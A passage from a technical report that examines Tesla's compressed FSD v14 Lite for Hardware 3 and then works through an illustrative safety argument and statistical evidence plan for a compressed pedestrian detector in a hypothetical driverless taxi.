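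If the larger model used all of Hardware 4's bandwidth to read its weights 20 times a second, Hardware 3 could read them only 2.5 times a second. A car at 50 km/h would then travel 5.6 m between results, compared with 0.7 m on Hardware 4. To keep the original rate, Tesla would have to shrink the weights to an eighth of their size in memory. Storing 8-bit weights in 4 bits would only halve the size, so the network would also need to have a quarter as many weights. Tesla hasn't published the size of either model, but a reduction of that order would explain why it trained a smaller network instead of converting the large one.

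The older cars also have different cameras. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that Lite distils v14's behaviour into both the camera and the computer configuration of the older cars. The different cameras make new errors harder to find than in a quantized detector, which a developer can run on the same images as the original. To compare Lite with v14 this way, Tesla would have to convert recordings from the newer cameras or mount both sets on one car. If the newer cameras capture a distant pedestrian whom the older ones don't, distillation can't train Lite to detect that person.

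### Reports of overheating

Soon after the general release, some owners reported that their Hardware 3 computers were overheating. FSD switches off when the computer passes 90 °C and stays off until the computer cools. According to Stumpf, owners reported temperatures of up to 102 °C, and a few said they had needed a new computer. He cautions that these are anecdotes and that many other owners had no trouble.

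Lite may not be the cause. 凤凰网 points out that the same fault code appeared years earlier, usually because of low coolant, trapped air or a blocked radiator, and that Tesla hasn't confirmed a link. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Tesla FSD v14 Lite Update Causes Overheating and Hardware Failures* (2026), presents the model as the cause, but an AI system wrote that explanation from news articles, and the OECD warns readers not to take the entries as its official view.

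Even so, a safety argument for a compressed model should cover the overheating that the reports describe. A model can meet its deadline in a short test and still overheat the chip after an hour on a hot motorway. When FSD switches off, the driver has to take over at once, possibly in the middle of a junction. A driverless car would need a second computer or some other way to stop safely.

### Evidence for "significantly improved safety"

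Elluswamy called "significantly improved safety" the most important change in Lite. Tesla's release notes list better responses to pedestrians, traffic lights and vehicles that cut in, and fewer false slowdowns. Neither his post nor the notes give figures.

To support the claim, Tesla would need crash or intervention rates for both Lite and v12.6, preferably from the same cars. It doesn't appear to have published these or a comparison of Lite with v14 on Hardware 4. Public testing seems to consist mostly of owners' videos and impressions.

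The closest evidence is Tesla's October 2026 safety report for North America. Over 12 months, Tesla counted one major collision per 6.01 million miles with FSD engaged. It reports one per 2.03 million miles for Teslas driven manually with their active safety features on, and one per 0.66 million for the average US driver. The FSD count includes collisions up to five seconds after the system switches off. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that nobody has independently audited these figures.

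An overall rate can't show how safe Lite is. Lite had been on general release for at most about three months when the report came out, so it can account for only a small part of the year's driving. Suppose it drove 10% of the miles and crashed twice as often per mile as the other versions. Lite would then have one major collision per 3.3 million miles and the others one per 6.6 million, and the overall figure would still be one per 6.0 million.

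Tesla's Australian figures are even less informative about Lite. In a submission to the Australian Senate on 16 October, the company claimed 40% fewer collisions with FSD than without it. Tesla Mag's *160 millions de km en FSD et 40 % de collisions en moins* points out that Tesla doesn't explain how it counted collisions or over what period. Tesla was still developing Lite for Australia in September, so almost all of the 160 million km driven with FSD in Australia and New Zealand must have been in cars with Hardware 4. At the North American rate, there would be only about 17 major collisions over that distance, so the 40% figure is either very uncertain or based mostly on minor crashes.

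There are also reasons to expect Lite to be less safe than the Hardware 4 version. Tesla added automatic collision evasion to v14.3.9 on Hardware 4 but not to Lite, according to IT之家. Notebookcheck notes that Tesla doesn't promise Hardware 3 owners the same experience. For v15, which so far runs only on Hardware 4, Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in "critical interventions". It doesn't define these or say what it compared v15 with, but the claim suggests that Tesla measures interventions and could publish the same measure for Lite.

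### Which rules applied

Tesla didn't need permission to release Lite in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No federal standard requires a test of the neural network in a Level 2 system. NHTSA has required manufacturers since 2021 to report certain serious crashes involving driver assistance. These reports don't include the miles driven with each version, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from them.

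US federal rules therefore didn't require Tesla to publish a safety case, explain how it compressed the model or compare Lite with v12.6. Regulation No. 185 wouldn't have required this either, even in a country that applies it, because it doesn't cover Level 2 systems. In its Australian submission, Tesla argued that FSD complies with existing law because the driver must stay in control.

European countries require approval before drivers can use the system. The Netherlands provisionally approved FSD in April 2026, and at least twelve EU countries now allow it. EU-wide approval would need the votes of 15 member states with 65% of the population. Lite is a different model that runs on a different computer with different cameras, so an authority would have good reason to ask for separate tests. But manufacturers don't normally have to publish the test results they submit for approval, so European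 owners might learn little more than American ones.

Tesla released Lite in stages, which can reveal common faults before they reach everyone. The early-access phase lasted about three weeks. If 5,000 cars had each driven 500 miles with Lite in that time, they would have covered 2.5 million miles, less than half the average distance between major collisions in Tesla's report. The first drivers were also unusually careful, according to Tesla's rating. The early phase could therefore show that Lite wasn't failing constantly, but not that serious crashes had become rarer.

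### Better than the version it replaced?

Hardware 3 cars can't run the full v14, so their owners' alternative to Lite is v12.6. If Lite makes fewer dangerous mistakes than v12.6, that is a reason to release it, even though it is worse than the Hardware 4 version. The driver also remains in charge and can correct many of the mistakes. Electrek, which is very critical of how Tesla has treated these owners, calls fitting v14 onto a seven-year-old computer "a genuine achievement" and accepts that the safety improvements are real.

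That argument depends on which software Lite replaces. techAU reports that Hardware 3 cars in Australia still had the older Autopilot, which needs the driver's confirmation to go through a green light and switches off at roundabouts. Lite would do far more of the driving, which would give it more chances to make mistakes. A fair comparison would have to include the junctions and roundabouts that people used to drive themselves.

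The main objection is that owners can't check whether Lite is better. Suppose v12.6 made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and Lite made one every 5,000. After 3,000 miles with Lite, 55% of owners would have seen no such mistake, compared with 74% if they had kept v12.6. Many owners would prefer Lite because it steers more smoothly. Phil Duan, who works on self-driving at Tesla, similarly said that v15's advantage over v14 is hard to notice on any single drive and shows only over millions of miles.

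Tesla is in a much better position to check. At one major collision per 6 million miles, 600 million miles with each version would produce about 100 collisions. If v12.6 had 100 and Lite had 70, the difference of 30 would be more than twice its standard error of √170, or about 13. Half a million cars that each drove 300 miles a month with FSD would cover 600 million miles in four months. Tesla would also have to account for differences in season and road type, and for drivers who use Lite in places where they didn't use v12.6. It could publish the result without revealing anything about the model's design.

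### Hardware 3 will not drive without supervision

For years, Tesla marketed its cars as having all the hardware needed for full self-driving, and some buyers paid up to $15,000 for the software. In April 2026, Musk told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", citing its memory bandwidth. Hardware 3 cars still can't drive unsupervised with Lite. According to Asianet Newsable, owners who want unsupervised driving can trade in their car for a newer one or eventually have a new computer, cameras and wiring fitted. In December, Musk also promised discounts and a way to transfer the software to a new car, but gave no amounts or dates. In the Netherlands, 7,000 owners have joined a collective claim against Tesla.

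A good safety record for Lite would not show that Musk was wrong about the hardware, because the record would include the driver's corrections. Suppose that once every 5,000 miles Lite makes a mistake that would cause a crash, and drivers correct 999 out of 1,000 of these mistakes. The cars would crash once every 5 million miles with a driver and once every 5,000 miles without one.

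## A worked safety argument for one compressed detector

Tesla has published no safety argument for Lite, and SMIRK's developers never compressed their detector, so the complete argument here is for a hypothetical driverless taxi that operates in a city at up to 50 km/h. Its camera detector began as an FP32 network. Engineers removed 30% of its channels, retrained it and converted it to INT8. A second detector uses lidar. All numbers are illustrative.

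### From a collision target to a limit on misses

The argument starts with the vehicle because it has to link the detector's misses to crashes, as Salay and colleagues' method does. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, starts from a quantitative risk norm, which sets an acceptable frequency for each type of accident or near-accident. A category for "other" losses covers events nobody thought to list.

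Suppose the norm allows the taxi one serious collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours. The manufacturer reserves half of this for missed pedestrians and leaves the rest for wrong predictions, brake faults and other causes. Once in 1,000 hours, the taxi has to brake for a pedestrian in its path. If it missed such a person, it would seriously injure them half the time. The share of these encounters that the taxi may miss is then

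p = (R × b)/(λ × s) = (10⁻⁷ × 0.5)/(10⁻³ × 0.5) = 10⁻⁴

where R is the permitted number of serious collisions per hour, b the share reserved for misses, λ the number of encounters per hour and s the share of misses that cause serious injury. The taxi may therefore miss 1 in 10,000 encounters.

An encounter counts as missed if the taxi has not reported a box covering the pedestrian by the last moment when braking would prevent a collision. Missing the pedestrian in a few early images does not affect this count.

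The limit depends on the streets as well as the network. Near a school, encounters might be five times as frequent, which would lower the limit to 1 in 50,000. Instead of meeting that lower limit, the manufacturer could make the taxi drive more slowly there. If that reduced s from 1/2 to 1/10, the limit would return to 1 in 10,000. Gyllenhammar and colleagues propose adapting the driving in this way, but their method needs reliable estimates of the perception system's uncertainty, which they list as an open research problem for systems that use machine learning.

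### Two sensors and the misses they share

It takes a very large test to show that one network misses only 1 in 10,000 encounters, so the taxi relies on two. If each detector misses 1 in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. But heavy rain can impair both sensors, and a van can hide a pedestrian from both. Suppose 5% of each detector's misses have a cause that makes the other fail too. Both then miss the same person in

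0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

of encounters, or about 5 in 100,000. This is 50 times the figure for independent misses, though still only half the limit. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes. If engineers made the lidar detector's other misses ten times rarer, the total would fall only from 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000.

Compression can add reasons for both detectors to miss the same person. If engineers convert both networks with the same compiler, one bug can affect both. If they calibrate both on recordings from the same dry weeks, both may handle rain badly. If the shared part rose from 5% to 20%, the taxi would miss 20 people in 100,000 encounters, twice the limit, even though each detector still missed only 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the limit allows a shared part of almost 10%. Separate tests of the two detectors wouldn't reveal this increase, so an assessor also needs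 to know how often both miss the same person.

### Seven claims about the compressed detector

The manufacturer has to support these claims:

1. The program that engineers tested is the program in the taxi.
2. Compression has added few new errors.
3. In each part of the ODD, the camera detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the two detectors together miss at most 1 in 10,000.
4. Engineers have set the confidence and monitor thresholds again for the compressed detector.
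5. Results arrive on time.
6. Memory faults and attacks don't make pedestrians disappear unnoticed.
7. The manufacturer will notice if the detector performs worse after release.

According to Chen and colleagues, Assurance 2.0 uses "decomposition" for dividing a claim into narrower ones and "calculation" for deriving a number such as the miss limit. An assessor should check the decomposition for missing claims and the calculation for wrong inputs. The most doubtful input is probably the number of encounters per hour, because it varies by street.

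All the other claims depend on the first. Engineers can compute a cryptographic hash of the compiled program, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and the assessor can compare it with the hash of the program in the taxi. Identical files can still behave differently on different chips, so engineers should also run 100,000 images on both the test computer and the taxi's chip and check that the outputs are identical. This comparison also has to cover the processing before and after the network.

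### New errors in a paired test

For the second claim, engineers run the original and deployed programs on the same 10,000 recorded encounters. They choose difficult ones, with rain, dusk or partly hidden people, because easy encounters rarely reveal a difference.

| | Deployed program detects | Deployed program misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original detects | 9,948 | 12 |
| Original misses | 9 | 31 |

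The original detector misses 40 people (0.40%) and the deployed program misses 43 (0.43%). The deployed program misses 12 people the original detected and detects 9 the original missed. If new and corrected errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 66% of the time. These averages show no measurable harm from compression.

The true rate of new errors may be higher than the averages suggest. If it were 19.4 in 10,000, a test would produce 12 or fewer new errors only 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.19%. Before the test, the manufacturer had set a limit of 0.2%. It reasoned that difficult encounters make up a fifth of encounters on the road, so new errors at this limit would use 0.04 percentage points of the permitted 0.1% and leave the rest for other misses. The detector passes, but one more new error would have raised the bound to 0.21%, above the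 limit.

Testing both programs on the same people makes the comparison much more precise. The standard error of the difference is √(12 + 9), or 4.6 misses. With two separate samples of 10,000 people, it would be √(40 + 43), or 9.1, and engineers would need about four times as many encounters for the same precision.

The assessor must also check who the 12 people are. Suppose seven of them were pushing bicycles, and the recordings contain only 200 such people. The deployed program newly misses 3.5% of this group, so the assessor should reject the second claim even though the overall bound is low enough. To find the cause, engineers can take the pruned network as it was before conversion to INT8 and run it on the same recordings. If it already misses the seven, they need to change the pruning or retraining. Otherwise they should look at the conversion.

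Engineers can also use the 43 misses to help estimate the shared part, by running the lidar detector on the lidar data recorded in the same encounters. If it finds all 43 people, the shared part is at most about 7% with 95% confidence, below the 10% that the limit allows. This assumes that the camera's misses in difficult encounters are at least as likely to be shared as its misses on ordinary roads. With only about two misses for each of the 20 conditions in the ODD, the result could also hide one condition in which both detectors usually fail. For heavy rain, the manufacturer would have to collect more camera misses or take heavy rain out of the ODD.

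### How many encounters each condition needs

The paired test can't establish the miss rate on the road because its encounters are unusually difficult. The third claim needs encounters that represent the ODD. If a detector misses a share p of independent encounters, the chance of seeing no miss in n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

If the detector's miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent encounters falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 3/n.

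A taxi with only a camera would have to meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 with one detector, and showing that it does takes 30,000 encounters without a miss. If 5% of those encounters took place in a rare condition such as rain at night, the test would include only 1,500 of them, enough for a bound of 1 in 500 in that condition. If the manufacturer divides the ODD into 20 conditions by light, weather and type of road and tests each separately, it needs 600,000 encounters. With the lidar detector as a second channel, the camera's limit is 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 encounters per condition, or 60,000 in all.

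A good detector would usually fail a test that allows no misses. Suppose the camera detector misses 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required. It would get through all 60,000 encounters without a miss only once in 400 attempts. The manufacturer can avoid this with a larger test that allows a few misses. With 10,000 encounters in each of the 20 conditions, or 200,000 in total, up to four misses per condition keep the upper bound below 1 in 1,000. This detector would then have a 93% chance of passing in all 20 conditions. Engineers have to fix the number of encounters and permitted misses in advance, because the stated confidence would be too high if they could keep testing until the result looked good.

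The taxi has to brake for a pedestrian only once in 1,000 hours, so 200,000 such encounters would take 200 million hours of driving. The manufacturer therefore needs substitutes, such as dummies on a test track, simulation and recordings of people who crossed at a safe distance. The recordings are the easiest to collect, but people who step out suddenly are more often running or partly hidden than people who wait at the kerb, so they may be harder to detect. An assessor should ask for evidence that the substitutes are as difficult as the encounters they represent.

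### Why video images are not independent trials

At 25 images a second, 30,000 images make only 20 minutes of video, which might show 50 people. Consecutive images are nearly alike, so a detector that misses someone in one will probably miss them in the next. If the detector finds all 50 people, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3/50, or 6%, which is 600 times the bound of 3/30,000 calculated by treating each image as an independent test.

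Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two parameters, the probability of a failure (x) and the probability that another failure follows it (λ). In this model, a system passes n tests without failure with a probability of

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = x, the tests are independent. A detector that misses a pedestrian in 1 in 1,000 images then has a 5% chance of processing 3,000 images without a miss. If λ = 0.98, a run of misses lasts 50 images on average, or two seconds, and the same detector has a 94% chance of processing 3,000 images without a miss. Engineers would need about 150,000 images to reduce that chance to 5%. If λ = 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test. Salako and Zhao point out that a system with a failure rate worse than 1 in 10,000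 could then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

Their main example is the protection system of a nuclear power station. They calculate the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify while allowing, for example, a 5% chance that failures cluster. This confidence first rises as the system passes more tests, but eventually falls. After an extremely long run without failure, the assessor has to consider that the tests may be too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. The taxi detector's failures could go unnoticed if the people who label the recordings overlook the same darkly dressed pedestrians.

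Separate encounters can also be related, for example if 500 happened on one street on one evening. Engineers should count each pedestrian once, limit the number from any one place and day, and check whether the misses cluster. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat each decision by a safety monitor, rather than each camera image, as a trial, and accept that even these decisions are only approximately independent.

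### Thresholds, timing, faults and attacks

For the fourth claim, engineers choose the confidence and monitor thresholds using development recordings and keep them fixed during the tests. The monitor has to be on in every test of the deployed system. If it rejects a pedestrian the detector found, as SMIRK's monitor did with the road worker, the encounter counts as a miss.

Engineers have to count misses and false alarms separately for the monitor as well as the detector. Salako and Muhammad give an invented log of 50,000 monitor decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor couldn't tell how many were needless stops and how many were failures to stop. They find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Needless interventions are also hard to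 identify, because once the monitor has made the taxi brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to simulate it.

The fifth claim is that the detector finishes processing each camera image before the next one arrives 40 ms later. Engineers test this by running the detector for two hours at the highest permitted temperature, with all the taxi's other programs active. The test covers 180,000 images, but slow runs can cluster just as misses do, for example when the chip overheats. The taxi therefore also needs a timer that treats late results as missing and slows the taxi down after five in a row.

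For the sixth claim, engineers flip random bits in the deployed program's memory and search for the most harmful flips. They attack both the deployed program and a simulation with usable gradients. The acceptance rule is that no fault or attack may hide a pedestrian for more than 0.2 seconds without the lidar detector or another check detecting it. Robustness proofs could support this claim for small image changes if tools become able to handle a detector this large.

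### Certifying the system instead of the network

The case against setting one limit for every network under the UN rules also supports certifying the taxi as a whole. The taxi's camera detector may miss ten times as many people as the whole taxi does, so a rule that held each network to the taxi's limit would needlessly reject the detector. The same rule could accept a car with an excellent detector and slow brakes.

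But the argument for the system still depends on facts about its networks. If the assessor treated perception as a single unit, engineers would need 600,000 encounters in which the two detectors never missed the same person. They can use 200,000 representative encounters and 10,000 difficult ones instead only because they measure each detector separately and estimate how often both miss the same person, and those measurements apply to two particular programs.

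Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a significant software update changes the probability both of failures that a safety subsystem can catch and of failures it can't. After compression, a camera detector could have the same miss rate but miss more of the people whom the lidar detector also misses. An authority can therefore reasonably approve the taxi without certifying each network separately, but the approval should apply only to the pair of deployed programs that the authority assessed.

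### Miles on public roads

A manufacturer could try to avoid much of this argument by driving the taxi and counting collisions. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take over 12 years. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, they would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

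In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepts the calculation but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair for a manufacturer that already has many cars on the road, but it doesn't help one that needs the evidence before it can sell them.

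The largest body of evidence on driverless cars comes from the US taxi company Waymo, whose analysis covers more than 270 million miles in five areas up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. For serious injuries, its dashboard shows 47 fewer crashes up to March, a reduction of 94%, which implies about 3 instead of 50. Waymo (2026) also reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians up to March. Its earlier comparison over 56.7 million miles, accepted for publication in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, found a similar reduction of 92%.

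Waymo reported these figures about its own cars, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The reductions are still too large to be due to chance, and they are good evidence that a driverless fleet can injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo has almost reached RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. At the 2013 rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over Waymo's distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

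Waymo's record is not evidence for the safety of another company's compressed detector, and it would be weak evidence for a newly compressed network in Waymo's own cars. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if engineers perform them on the same version of the software. Under that rule, miles driven before compression don't count towards a reliability claim for the invented taxi's compressed detector.

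### Carrying evidence over to a changed version

Discarding all earlier evidence is wasteful if the change was small. Zhao and colleagues offer an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test, then updates these probabilities with the results. Few assessors could justify such a complete statement. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The calculation then uses the least favourable probabilities that fit this statement.

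With that prior confidence of 90%, a car must drive 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, compared with 275 million in RAND's calculation. With a prior confidence of only 10%, it must drive 476 million. The reduction therefore comes from the prior belief, which needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

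For a new version, the assessor also states how confident they are that it is no worse than the old one. The table shows how many miles the new version must drive without a death after the old one has driven 69 million miles without one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had strong grounds for believing that the old version met its design goal but believes only that the new one is probably no worse.

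The calculation depends on the product of the failure limit and the amount of testing, so we can convert it from miles to encounters. Suppose the assessor was 90% confident that the original camera detector missed at most 1 in 100,000 encounters. The original then needed about 750 encounters without a miss to show that it met the limit of 1 in 1,000. The compressed detector would need about 210 more if the assessor were 99% confident that it was no worse than the original, or 1,850 more if the assessor were 80% confident. Without any prior belief, the compressed detector would need 3,000 encounters without a miss.

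The paired test doesn't justify that confidence. If we start with no preference between the two detectors, 12 new errors and 9 corrected ones give a 26% probability that the compressed detector is no worse. At 26%, the method requires about 4,600 encounters, more than testing from scratch would, so the manufacturer gains nothing from the old evidence. If the test had found 3 new errors and 15 corrected ones, the probability would have been 99.8%, and the old evidence would have saved most of the testing.

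Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the same approach to a change of surroundings. In their invented example, a car that has driven in winter continues in summer, and the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. With that assumption, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Their method assumes that the car stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work. The taxi's manufacturer could therefore use this method to support moving the compressed detector to an easier city, but not to justify the compression.

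The safety case templates also mention growth models, which predict the reliability of new software from the trend in earlier failures. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning but not for safety decisions. Growth models are especially unsuitable for compression, because we can't predict the damage from one conversion to INT8 from a trend of steady improvement.

### Watching the fleet after release

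For the seventh claim, the manufacturer needs a signal that reacts quickly. If 1,000 taxis each drive 10 hours a day, the fleet has to brake for about 10 pedestrians a day. At the permitted miss rate, the camera detector would miss one of these every 100 days, so it could take years to notice that misses had doubled.

The camera and lidar detectors also disagree about people who are in no danger, and these disagreements are much more common. Suppose the lidar detectors report a million pedestrians a day near the road, and the camera detectors fail to report 2,000 of them. If that number rose to 2,200 after an update, the increase would be more than four times the standard error of about 45. Repeated sightings of the same people make the real uncertainty larger, but a few days of data should be enough to detect the increase.

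This comparison leaves out people whom both detectors miss. To look for them, the manufacturer can have people label a random sample of recordings.

The manufacturer can also release the detector in stages, as Tesla did with Lite. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues that conservatively predicts how likely a fleet is to operate without failure over a limited period. The manufacturer can extend the release as the taxis collect evidence. Before the release starts, the manufacturer should write down how large an increase in misses would make it withdraw the update.

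### Evidence to ask for

The limits in the table are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance limit | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing 1 in 10,000 encounters is rare enough | Data on how often people step into the taxi's path and how severe the injuries would be | At most one serious collision in 10 million hours, half of it reserved for misses | More frequent encounters or worse injuries than assumed |
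| The tested program is in the taxi | Matching hashes, and outputs for 100,000 images on both computers | No differences | Another compiler setting, or one different output |
| Compression added few new errors | Paired test on 10,000 difficult encounters | Upper bound of 0.2%, with no concentration in one group | A thirteenth new error, or seven among 200 people pushing bicycles |
| The camera detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 independent, representative encounters in each of 20 conditions | At most four misses per condition | A fifth miss in any condition, or test encounters that are easier than real ones |
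| The detectors rarely miss the same person | Lidar results for the camera's misses | Upper bound of 10% on the shared part | A type of weather or a compiler bug that disables both |
| The thresholds suit the compressed detector | Thresholds fixed before the tests, and the monitor on throughout | Rejected pedestrians count as misses, with at most one needless emergency stop in 1,000 hours | A group of people whom the monitor often rejects |
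| Results arrive on time | Two hours at the highest permitted temperature with all programs active | 40 ms per image, and the taxi slows after five late results | Overheating in service, or a timer that fails to react |
| Faults and attacks don't hide pedestrians unnoticed | Random and targeted bit flips, and attacks on the deployed program | No unnoticed loss for more than 0.2 seconds | One bit or one altered image that hides a person for longer |
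| The manufacturer will notice a decline | Disagreements between the detectors, labelled samples and a staged release | Withdrawal if the camera detectors' failures to report people seen by lidar rise by 10% | A collision that reveals a decline the monitoring had missed |
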